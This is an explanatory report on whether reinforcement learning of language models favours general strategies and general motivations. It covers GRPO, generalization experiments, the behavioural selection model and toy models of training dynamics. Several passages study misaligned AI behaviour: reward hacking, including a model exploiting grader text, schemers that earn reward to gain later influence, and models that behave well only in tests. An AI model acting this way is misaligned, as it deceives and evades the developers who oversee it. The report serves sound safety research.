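# Does large-scale reinforcement learning select for widely general cognitive strategies?

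## What reinforcement learning changes in a model, and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine-learning model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring procedure gives the outcome a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever produced high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have long used RL to build agents for board games, video games and robots. Developers of large language models now apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The base model for a stage of RL is the model as it was before that stage.

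A recurring claim about RL is that training on many kinds of task should favour ways of thinking that work in many circumstances, because these earn reward across tasks, while a trick that works on only one kind of task earns reward only there. Training on one narrow kind of task may produce such tricks. The claim bears on how well a model will handle tasks it wasn't trained on, and on what aims will guide it in them.

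### One training step

In RL terms, a language model is a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. An environment is a task setting with its own rules and way of computing reward. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the scored result.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple case. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it by RL alone on mathematics, coding and logic problems. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 rollouts for each. A program then scored the rollouts, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against test cases. Rollouts that put their reasoning between the required tags earned a further reward, but no reward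 depended on the content of the reasoning. RL in which a program checks the final answer is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of training open language models, where a verifiably correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero.

Next comes a comparison within each group of 16. DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. With G rollouts for one question, the "advantage" of rollout i is

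$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r is the reward and std the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing at that step.

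The last part is the change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic form for a prompt x and a completion y:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx (R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here R is the reward and b is a baseline. The second factor is the direction to move the weights θ to make this exact completion more probable. GRPO replaces the bracketed term with the advantage, so the update moves the weights towards the completion if the advantage is positive and away from it if negative. To limit how far the model changes, GRPO clips the update once a completion's probability has shifted beyond a set ratio, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

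DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. The model's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the procedure can reinforce a way of solving problems only if it appears in a rollout. One that the model does not yet produce will start to appear only if updates to other behaviour happen to make it likely enough.

### From reward to internal computation

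The reward applies to a whole rollout, which the model generates token by token. Deciding which parts of the rollout deserve the credit is called credit assignment. GRPO with a single final reward does very little of this, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *DeepSeekMath* explains. It therefore reinforces a mistake on the way to a correct answer as much as the decisive step. The method still works because of averaging across many rollouts. A habit that appears equally often in good and bad rollouts is pushed both ways and stays about as common as it was, while a habit that appears mostly in good rollouts becomes more common.

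Longer rollouts require more averaging to distinguish useful actions from mistakes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts reasoning rollouts at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over 10 to 100 or more turns routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In such a rollout, one wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. The survey found 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for assigning credit to smaller parts of a rollout.

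The update changes the weights to make the written tokens more probable, but the formula does not single out the computation that produced them. If a model reached the right answer by a general method, the update may strengthen that method. It may also build a direct link from this question to this answer, since that also makes the same tokens more probable. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* summarizes RL as "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Its first version described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. A correction withdrew this as untrue in general for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, and replaced it with the weaker claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

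Reward acts directly on the model's behaviour and only indirectly on the computation inside it. In this report, a "cognitive pattern" is any computation in the model that influences its actions, following *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A pattern is "selected" when its influence grows because it caused rewarded behaviour.

### Two policies with the same training score

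Two different policies can both earn full reward on every training task. One is a lookup table, which stores a good action for each situation that came up in training. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical model of training, presents such a table as the limiting case of a policy that earns high reward without representing the concept of reward. The other policy follows a general procedure, such as working out a route from the positions of the walls. The advantage formula depends only on rewards, which are equal here, so training scores can't be used to distinguish the two policies.

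The Atari games that researchers used as a standard benchmark for RL agents were deterministic, so the same button presses always led to the same result. An algorithm called the Brute, which was close to a lookup table, exploited this by remembering the best sequence of presses it had found so far. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compares it with DQN, a neural network that learned to play from the screen. The Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix against DQN's 3,501, but only 1.1 on Freeway against DQN's 32.2. When the researchers made the games repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chose, the Brute's Asterix score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

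The Brute memorises by design, but neural networks can also end up memorising without anyone intending it. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this with agents in simulated mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on unseen ones. Agents reached optimal training reward with all four training sets. Test reward rose with the number of training mazes, and agents trained on only 10 did badly on every type of maze. The team also randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes, so that at the highest flip rate there was no rule to learn. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the optimum in training. RL can evidently train a network to memorise answers when there is no general rule to learn. A separate and more interesting question is what RL does when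 a general rule and a memorised answer would both work.

The strategies available to a language model seldom differ as sharply as a table and a procedure. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a task in which the model is given the source code of a function and a target output, and must find a string of digits that the function turns into that output. Derivation, case analysis and brute-force enumeration can each earn the reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that the function reverses the string and then adds one to each digit. Given the output 432, a model can subtract one from each digit and reverse the result to get 123, or it can try up to a thousand candidates. Both methods work for three digits, but twelve digits allow a trillion candidates, which is too many to enumerate. Enumeration is still general in another way, because it works on any of these functions without insight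 into them, as long as the inputs are short. A strategy is general only relative to some range of tasks, so anyone who claims that RL favours general strategies has to specify the range.

We can tell such policies apart by testing them on new tasks. Transfer is a change in performance or behaviour on tasks outside the training set, caused by training on the tasks within it. New mazes from the same generator are an easy test of transfer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ from the training tasks in some systematic way, such as longer strings or a different subject, are a harder one. Results on the two kinds of test can differ. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two base models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many OOD tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

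Another measure, Pass@N, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If R(x) is the chance of solving problem x on one attempt, then

$$\text{Pass@}N = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-R(x))^N\right]$$

where the expectation averages over the problems. Consider a model that solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half never. Its Pass@1 is 45% and its Pass@1024 is 50%. A model that solves every problem 1% of the time has a Pass@1 of 1% and a Pass@1024 of nearly 100%. Researchers compare base and trained models in this way to see whether RL has brought new problems within reach or has made existing successes more frequent. The comparison is imperfect, because lucky guesses count too, and with a thousand attempts at a short numerical answer there may be quite a few.

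### The claim and its three questions

The claim compares two kinds of cognitive pattern in a model trained across many environments. One raises reward in many of those environments, while the other, a narrow heuristic, helps in only one kind of situation. If the two are equally useful where both apply, and equally easy to learn, the widely useful pattern should gain more influence over the trained model, because more rollouts strengthen it. The claim depends heavily on these two conditions. Factors other than reward, including pretraining and a bias towards simplicity, also make some patterns more likely to be learned. Together they form an implicit prior, and a strong enough prior can favour the narrow heuristic.

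The claim also has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker is that widely useful patterns receive more reinforcement in total. The stronger is that they come to control what the model does, including in settings that were not in its training. The weaker reading could be true without the stronger if thousands of narrow heuristics, each the best available in its own environment, together governed nearly all behaviour and left the general patterns with little influence. *Reward is not the optimization target* contains an early and cautious version of the argument. It suggests that with a broad curriculum, thinking about reward might be reinforced both in solving mazes and in writing sonnets, while patterns specific to one task are reinforced only in that task. It immediately adds that the same training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

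That example concerns an aim, where the maze and string examples concerned methods. It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Does RL favour general strategies? A strategy is a cognitive pattern for solving problems, such as working backwards or trying every option.
2. Does RL favour general motivations? A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions the model expects to bring about a certain result, such as passing the tests or pleasing the grader. The word describes how behaviour depends on expected results, and implies nothing about feelings.
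3. Does more scale, or more variety in training, strengthen either effect?

Evidence about strategies does not carry over to motivations. A poor strategy usually fails on new tasks, but a motivation may not be apparent even to someone who watches every action in training. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally, and learning more requires a test in which the goal and the red object are in different places. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on behavioural selection, argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

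Scale and variety should also be considered separately, although large training runs tend to increase both. In the maze study by Zhang and colleagues, training on more mazes improved performance on unseen ones. Training longer on the same few mazes did not, and a few agents with small training sets got worse on unseen mazes as training continued. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that greater variety in RL also affects motivations, by making a model more likely to start reasoning about how to obtain reward.

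### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Much of the case for the claim is argument. Argument can make a tendency plausible and its assumptions explicit, but it cannot show how large the tendency is, and most of the dispute is about size. Mathematical models turn the assumptions into quantities, such as how far an improvement in one environment carries over to another, and give conditions under which the general pattern wins. Only measurement can settle whether real training meets those conditions, and *Physics of RL* proposes experiments on language models to find out.

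Controlled experiments can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they are the best evidence about causes, but their tasks are artificial and their training runs are small. Scaling trends, which show how performance changes as training compute or the number of environments grows, come closer to the conditions the claim is about. But scores can rise for several reasons, including that the model has learned more narrow heuristics, and trends do not always continue. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of RL runs and found that how well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training mixture and the subject tested.

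Real training runs show what happens at full scale, but they usually lack a comparison run in which only one factor differs. During DeepSeek's training, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" while rechecking its work rose suddenly. *DeepSeek-R1* treats this as a distinct change in how the model reasons. This is good evidence that RL with a bare correctness reward can make rechecking more common, and rechecking looks useful well beyond mathematics. Because there was no matching run on a narrower set of problems, it is weaker evidence that variety in the training tasks caused the change.

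## The argument that training favours widely useful patterns, and its gaps

The expectation that varied training produces general habits such as rechecking rests on an argument about selection. The most explicit version of this argument is the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed to predict AI systems' motivations. The model treats an AI's decisions as the joint product of many cognitive patterns, some active only in particular contexts. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the AI's actions depend on it, which one could in principle measure by disabling the pattern and recording how much the probabilities of different actions change. Which patterns gain influence depends partly on the implicit prior and partly on fitness, meaning how much the behaviour a pattern causes leads to that pattern being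 reinforced.

### The premises

Mallen and Shlegeris do not number their steps, but the part of their reasoning that concerns generality comes down to four premises:

1. RL increases the influence of patterns that cause high-scoring behaviour.
2. A widely applicable pattern earns reward in many environments, so it collects more updates than a pattern that works in only one.
3. A collection of narrow rules does badly in each new environment until training adds a rule for it. Meanwhile, a general pattern that already works there gains influence.
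4. One general pattern may take up fewer of the model's parameters than the many narrow rules needed to do the same work.

The argument's least controversial premise is that reward strengthens the patterns that led to it. Suppose a robot's network contains a circuit that makes it grab whenever rubbish comes near. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, RL tends to strengthen the circuit. Even this holds only on average, because the update affects circuits indirectly.

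The claim about the number of updates assumes that they all strengthen one pattern. A model might instead learn to check its work in algebra and in programming separately, using different weights for each. An observer would see one general habit, but the network would contain two narrow ones, and practising one would not improve the other. Mallen acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Physics of RL*, agreeing that varied RL might favour generally applicable patterns if updates to them transfer across environments.

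New environments can favour general abilities because the model meets them before it has learned rules specific to them. Suppose a model has learned a separate rule for each of fifty environments and then meets a fifty-first. None of the rules fits, but the model can infer from the instructions what would score well. Rollouts that use this inference score higher than rollouts that apply an ill-fitting rule, so the update favours the inference. This requires that the model can already make such inferences to some degree. It also requires a steady supply of unfamiliar environments, because the pressure disappears once the model has a good rule for everything in the training run.

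The appeal to parameters is a simplicity argument, and *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two versions of it. In the first, a model that uses fewer parameters to store its goals has more left for other things that earn reward, so simplicity matters only through reward. In the second, the training algorithm is biased towards simple solutions even when the alternatives score just as well. If a lookup table and a general procedure both earn full reward, only such a bias could decide between them. The saving also depends on the number of environments. A general procedure needs some parameters of its own, so with only three or four environments, a few small rules may well use fewer.

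Mallen and Shlegeris support the argument with an analogy to pretraining. Training a language model on a passage makes that exact sequence of words more likely, and also strengthens general regularities that help to predict it, such as grammar. Grammar helps with nearly every later passage, while the exact sequence may never come up again. They take the success of increasingly large language models as evidence that much of what such models learn consists of general regularities, and that these become more general with scale.

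The analogy shows that gradient training on varied data can favour general patterns over memorised ones. How far this carries over to RL is less clear. Pretraining corrects the model at every token of human-written text, so it can teach a regularity that the model would never have produced on its own. RL can only score what the model produces. RL runs also reuse the same environments many times, which gives a narrow habit many more chances to raise reward than a memorised sentence has to lower pretraining loss.

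### Ten thousand rollouts

A shared pattern's advantage over a narrow rule depends on how much learning transfers between environments. Suppose, as an invented example, that a training run spreads 10,000 rollouts evenly over 100 environments. A narrow rule that applies in one environment gets 100 rollouts of practice, while a pattern that all the environments share completely gets 10,000. Complete sharing is unrealistic, so suppose instead that only 5% of each update made elsewhere carries over. In any given environment, the shared pattern then gets the equivalent of 595 rollouts (100 local ones plus 5% of the other 9,900), almost six times as many as the narrow rule.

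In general, with $E$ environments, $n$ rollouts in each and a transferred fraction $\tau$, the shared pattern's effective practice in one environment is

$$n\,[1 + \tau(E-1)]$$

The table keeps the total at 10,000 rollouts and the transferred fraction at 5%, and varies only the number of environments.

| Environments | Practice for a narrow rule | Effective practice for the shared pattern | Ratio |
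|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 100 | 595 | 5.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 509.5 | 50.95 |

With a fixed training budget, adding environments reduces the total practice the shared pattern gets. Its advantage relative to the narrow rules still grows, because they get so little practice.

More practice does not always give a pattern more influence, however. If a narrow rule takes only 50 rollouts to learn, it will work well long before the shared pattern's extra practice could matter. Once every rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO reinforces neither pattern further. The example also assumes that both patterns are active in every rollout. If the model instead uses the general pattern in a tenth of its rollouts and narrow rules in the rest, the general pattern gets 10 local rollouts plus 5% of 990, or 59.5, while the narrow rule gets 90. A widely useful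 pattern can therefore lose to a narrow rule if it starts out rare.

Transfer may even be negative, since an update that helps in one environment can do harm in another. If each outside rollout undid 1% of a local rollout's worth of learning, the 9,900 outside rollouts would cancel 99 of the 100 local ones. The argument is thus very sensitive to the amount of transfer, which nobody can work out from first principles. *Physics of RL* replaces these fixed counts with equations in which the frequency and skill of competing patterns change together.

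### Three earlier positions

Before the behavioural selection model, the dispute was mostly about whether training environments would reward general intelligence. Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) contrasted two hypotheses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) The "easy paths" hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence greatly outperforms narrow skill and can be approached through small improvements. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks, and that most models will get stuck with specialised skills.

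Ngo took the hard-paths view seriously because researchers had often expected a task to require general intelligence, only for a narrow system to solve it, as happened with chess, Go and StarCraft. Human evolution is weak evidence against the view, since only a species that did become generally intelligent could ask the question. Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which the members of some animal species are given as many neurons as humans have, without added weight or energy use, and only their brains evolve for a hundred million years. Ngo expected most species to develop further narrow abilities suited to their surroundings, and few to reach advanced mathematics.

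In the comments, one critic objected that a lack of good environments was not holding the field back. The critic argued that nobody had failed to solve Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers were far from exhausting the games they already had. Another pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had picked up many human-like concepts just by predicting text. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was some evidence that environments mattered less, and that the claim was much weaker when applied to 2020 than to later decades.

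Ngo's forecast has held up fairly well on the importance of environments. Epoch AI's *State of RL envs*, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments, describes creating varied, high-quality tasks as a key bottleneck for scaling RL. This doesn't establish the hard-paths hypothesis, because a developer could run short of useful environments even if most of them rewarded general skills. A language model also starts RL with many general patterns that Ngo's hypothetical agents would have had to learn from their environments.

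David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton were much more optimistic. In "Reward is enough" (2021), they hypothesised that one can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. They argued that an agent in a single, sufficiently complex environment keeps meeting situations unlike those in its past, and must generalise to go on earning reward. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted that such an agent could learn to cope with new situations, but doubted that it would cope with new tasks, because an agent that has only ever observed one reward signal has no basis for adapting when the signal changes significantly. They recommended giving agents several rewards at once, as separate numbers. Training across several environments partly answers the objection, but only if the environments really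 reward different things.

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Alex Turner argued that although training selects for behaviour that earns reward, the trained agent will not necessarily aim at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly care about other things. Likewise, if an agent has only ever put away rubbish, training has strengthened its rubbish-related patterns, and it will not necessarily press the button that dispenses reward, even if it understands what the button does. The inference Turner rejected is separate from the argument about generality, though the two are easily confused.

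Critics replied that when earning reward and completing the task require different actions, a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Turner's argument relied partly on thoughts about reward being absent early in training. In 2025, Turner added a note conceding that pretraining could make such thoughts available from the start, which the original essay had missed, and that RL from human feedback might well reinforce them. Argument alone cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which patterns are present and how often reward and task completion diverge.

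### Few kinds of reward

A training run can contain thousands of tasks but reward them in only a few ways. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it highly plausible that developers will use only a handful of reward functions, such as a suite of test cases and one fixed reward model (a trained model that scores answers). A model could then earn the maximum reward with one motivation for each reward function, so it would need only one for a thousand programming environments that all run hidden tests.

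This objection weakens the claim about motivations much more than the claim about strategies. A model that aims only to pass tests still has to write a parser in one task and repair a database in another, and no short list of tricks will cover both. Varied tasks therefore push the model towards general problem-solving even if the scoring never changes. The pressure on its motivations depends on how many situations there are in which different aims would lead to different scores. Epoch AI's interviewees reported rapid growth in environments built on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. This growth surely makes the tasks more varied, but whether it also makes the incentives more varied depends on how developers grade the work.

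### Behaviour that never appears

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that many current models finish training without certain kinds of reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) simply because they never tried them, so RL had nothing to reinforce. RL likewise cannot reinforce a useful general strategy that the model never tries.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how narrow the result can be when successes are rare. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 hard mathematics problems of which it solved about 2% on a single attempt. They used GRPO with a group of 16 rollouts per problem. The successes were concentrated on a few problems, and even if every problem had the same 2% success rate, only about 28% of groups would contain a success. Reward rose at first, but the model drifted towards memorising the solutions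 it had already found, and after 500 updates it solved fewer problems within several attempts than the base model did. When the researchers mixed in successful solutions obtained with hints, the model learned to solve problems that had been out of its reach.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) surveys further evidence that RL tends to stay close to what the base model can already produce. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, with up to 1,024 attempts allowed, the RL-trained model could solve between 0 and 1% of the problems on two mathematics benchmarks that the base model could not. These results come from particular models and training recipes, and the experiment with hints suggests that developers can ease this limit.

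Variety may also help here, because a general pattern doesn't have to be discovered separately in every environment. If a model discovers on easy problems that testing a conjecture on small cases helps, and the habit transfers, the habit will start to appear in rollouts on hard problems where the model would not otherwise have found it. A narrow trick that works only on the hard problems can't be learned on easy ones first. But this again assumes transfer, which the argument cannot establish.

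### Early learning and pretraining

A pattern that becomes common early in training may prevent a better one from developing later. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that tries a clumsy form of reward hacking, gets caught and penalised a few times, and never tries the subtle version that would have earned reward. They concede that their model will not be very helpful for predicting motivations if updates depend this heavily on the patterns already present.

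*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, isolates the mechanism. Its simplest case has three possible actions, two of which earn the same high reward. An action's update depends on how much better than average its reward is and on how often the model takes it. The two good actions beat the average by the same amount, so whichever starts out more common gets the larger update, becomes more common still, and eventually dominates. If the two start out equally common and the model learns from small samples, luck in the first few steps can decide which one dominates.

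A head start matters less when one pattern earns more reward than another. Geodesic also modelled a choice between honest work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a hack that always succeeds. If the hack was rare at the start, the model learned honest work first but switched to the hack with enough further training. On this account, early learning permanently decides which pattern prevails when both score equally, but only delays a pattern that scores better. The model has only one task, though, and Geodesic lists the effect of training on many tasks as an open question.

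Researchers also disagree about whether the order of learning matters much in real networks. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that in some settings ordinary training picks solutions much like those you would get by drawing random networks until one fitted the data. In that case, the order would be irrelevant. Order does seem to matter in biological evolution, which has to build organisms in small steps, apparently making wheels very hard to evolve. Carlsmith guesses that it matters for AI training too.

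Later training does not remove everything a model learned earlier. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that the Tulu 3 models had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. During the later stages, including RLVR, the quirks sometimes grew and sometimes weakened, but they generally did not disappear. The paper found no simple way to predict whether a quirk would grow or weaken. The result has limited significance, because RL puts little pressure on quirks that do not affect whether an answer is correct.

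Pretraining is the largest source of such early learning for language models. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect. OpenAI noted that Tice and colleagues had not tested whether these effects persist through the reasoning training that frontier models undergo. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, however, that the assistant character developers instil before RL may not remain stable during RL, especially if RL uses as much computation as pretraining.

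A strong prior from pretraining need not count against general strategies. Base language models already break problems into steps and look for mistakes in many subjects, so general strategies may well start with the advantage of being common. It is harder to say which motivations start with this advantage, because pretraining text describes people and machines with many kinds of aims.

### Three kinds of motivation with the same reward

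Even if training does favour general patterns, it does not follow that RL selects for any particular motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect the test results and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns survive into deployment, and those patterns affect what happens in the world afterwards. A motivation aimed at any point along this chain can lead to the same actions in training.

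A *fitness-seeker* aims at being selected, or at something that closely determines selection. The most familiar kind is the reward-seeker, which aims at reward itself. OpenAI gives an example from a late training checkpoint. The model was asked for a random odd number, but it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

A *schemer* aims at something further along the chain. For example, it might want as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and earn reward now because it needs influence later to achieve that goal.

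The remaining possibility, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, is a mixture of motives that lie earlier in the chain. One motive might be to pass the tests, including any that are wrong, and another to write in a style that the reward model scores highly. With the right weighting, these too produce the highest-scoring behaviour, without the agent representing reward or the future. If the reward is flawed, the motivation that the developers wanted scores lower than all of these, because an agent that aims to write correct code will fail a test that expects a wrong answer.

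In the ideal case the three do equally well, so reward does not favour one over the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up to the original model, concludes that which one emerges, if any, depends on the implicit prior. Real systems would fall short of the ideal. For example, a schemer might misjudge an opportunity to seize power and get caught, or a mixture of motives might be badly tuned for a new environment. These differences could matter a good deal, but they depend on the details of the training run.

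Simplicity seems to count against the mixture. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single aim that applies in every context, and Redwood Research suggests that such patterns may benefit from reinforcement in more circumstances. This generality argument favours two very different motivations at once. The schemer also needs reasoning to connect its distant goal to doing well now, and to recognise when that connection fails and it should stop. If it never needs to stop during training, that circuitry may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

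A simpler goal may in any case free up very little of a model's capacity. Carlsmith roughly estimates how much for a model with a trillion parameters, assuming that at most 1% of its capacity stores concepts as complex as honesty and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Each concept then takes up no more than a millionth of the model. Models with all sorts of goals will need these concepts anyway to understand their situation, so a more complicated goal only requires the extra capacity to point to a concept that is already there.

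The main consideration on the other side is speed. Carlsmith supposes that a network can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input, and that a schemer uses at least ten of them to work out that it should do well in training. That is about 0.1% of its computation, a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal might save. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and percentages of computation and parameters are hardly comparable. The calculation may also not apply to a model that can remember its decision instead of working it out each time.

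Pressure for speed favours narrow rules over general motivations, because a model can apply a narrow rule without reasoning about consequences. The usual reply is that a model with a general motivation can also use narrow rules. A model that seeks reward, for example, could rely on quick habits nearly all the time and override them only when they would reduce its reward. This reply is plausible and considerably weakens the argument from speed. But it also makes the general motivation very hard to detect, because in ordinary circumstances the model would behave exactly as if it had only the habits.

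Another argument is based on counting possible goals. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while few goals would make an agent care about reward for its own sake, so a training process that picked at random among high-scoring models would probably pick a schemer. Carlsmith uses an analogy to show the weakness of this reasoning. If Bob can reach ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones, that tells us little about where he ate unless we know what he likes. Similarly, training reaches some kinds of solution more easily than others, and nobody knows these tendencies well. The same counting also implies that there are an enormous number of high-scoring mixtures. Carlsmith still gave the argument some weight, and in 2023 put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model with ordinary training on varied real-world tasks.

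### Selection by developers

Developers add another selection process to RL when they test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike the results. This probably strengthens the tendency towards general strategies, because a developer who compares training recipes on unfamiliar tasks will keep the recipes whose models do well on them.

The effect on motivations is harder to predict. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, in which they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker that believes the offer will take it and reveal its motivation. A schemer will decline because it would lose its influence if it were found out, and a fitness-seeker that aims at deployment instead of reward will also decline. Redwood Research therefore warns that repeated training against visible reward-seeking could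 leave developers with a motivation that is harder to notice. Unlike discarding a model that fails, training it until it passes puts direct pressure on it to behave well only in tests.

In a follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen concedes a larger omission. The model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the dominant cause of its motivations, and barely covers culture. Much of what people want today comes more from cultural change than from selection in the ancestral environment. Mallen expects something similar for AI systems as they gain better memory, communicate more with one another and acquire some control over their own learning. If so, the motivations that RL favoured could change after training.

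## Mathematical models of strategies competing during training

Whether a general strategy wins depends on how common it is, how well it works, how fast its rivals improve and how much learning transfers. All of these change during training and affect one another. Simple equations can model them together and make clear which assumptions a prediction depends on.

### One environment

Suppose a model has two ways of attempting a task. With probability p it uses a general pattern, which succeeds at rate a. Otherwise it uses a narrow rule, which succeeds at rate b. If success earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

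$$R = pa + (1-p)b$$

Let a single number z stand in for the weights that control the choice, with $p = \sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that p always lies between 0 and 1. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1−p), which gives

$$\frac{dR}{dz} = p(1-p)(a-b)$$

The difference a−b is the general pattern's advantage. The factor p(1−p) is small when either pattern is rare, because few rollouts then help compare the two. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the gradient is 0.00196 at p = 0.02 and 0.025 at p = 0.5, almost thirteen times as large.

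A rare pattern therefore spreads very slowly at first. If z changes at a rate equal to this gradient, p takes about 568 units of time to rise from 0.02 to 0.5, and about 5,114 units if it starts at 0.002.

The narrow rule also improves during training. Suppose another number v controls its success rate, so that b = σ(v). The gradient on v is (1−p)b(1−b), or 0.245 at the start, which is 125 times the gradient on z, because the model uses the narrow rule in 98% of its rollouts. If both numbers learn equally fast, b reaches 0.6 in less than two units of time. The two patterns are then equally good, and training stops favoring the general pattern while the model still uses it in only about 2% of rollouts. If b continues to 0.7, training favors the narrow rule. The general pattern therefore has to take over before the narrow rule catches up, or have an advantage that the narrow rule can't match.

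The effect of a pattern's initial rarity depends on the update rule. In the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe competing types in a population, z changes at the rate a−b however rare the pattern is. The rise to one half would then take 39 units from 0.02 and 62 from 0.002. Starting ten times rarer would therefore add 23 units, whereas under ordinary gradient ascent it makes the rise take nine times as long.

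Geodesic derives how fast a head start grows between two equally successful patterns when a third usually fails. The ratio of the two good patterns follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = A\,(p_1-p_2)$$

where A is the amount by which both beat the average. For example, let the good patterns start at 4% and 2% and always succeed, while the remaining 94% of rollouts always fail. By the time the overall success rate reaches 90%, the lead of two to one has grown to about eleven to one, although reward never favoured either.

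Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motivations. In its model, an aligned and a misaligned pattern complete the training task equally often, and an ineffective one tends to fail. Simulated runs that started with different mixtures of the two effective patterns had identical success curves in training. On tasks where the two patterns led to different actions, only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well.

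### Many environments

*Physics of RL* extends the competition to many environments. Its general pattern is reasoning about reward, and the rival in each environment is a "local skill" that works without such reasoning, but the same equations could describe a problem-solving strategy. The model depends on three quantities:

- The *skill gap* is the difference a−b.
- *Learnability* is how fast a skill improves for a given amount of relevant practice.
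- *Transfer* is the fraction that carries over between environments, as before, but the use of a pattern and skill at it can now transfer by different amounts.

A reconstruction from the essay's verbal description, with a = σ(u) and the rest of the notation as above, gives for environment i:

$$\dot z_i = \lambda_z\sum_j T^{z}_{ij}\,p_j(1-p_j)(a_j-b_j)$$

$$\dot u_i = \lambda_u\sum_j T^{u}_{ij}\,p_j\,a_j(1-a_j)$$

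$$\dot v_i = \lambda_v\sum_j T^{v}_{ij}\,(1-p_j)\,b_j(1-b_j)$$

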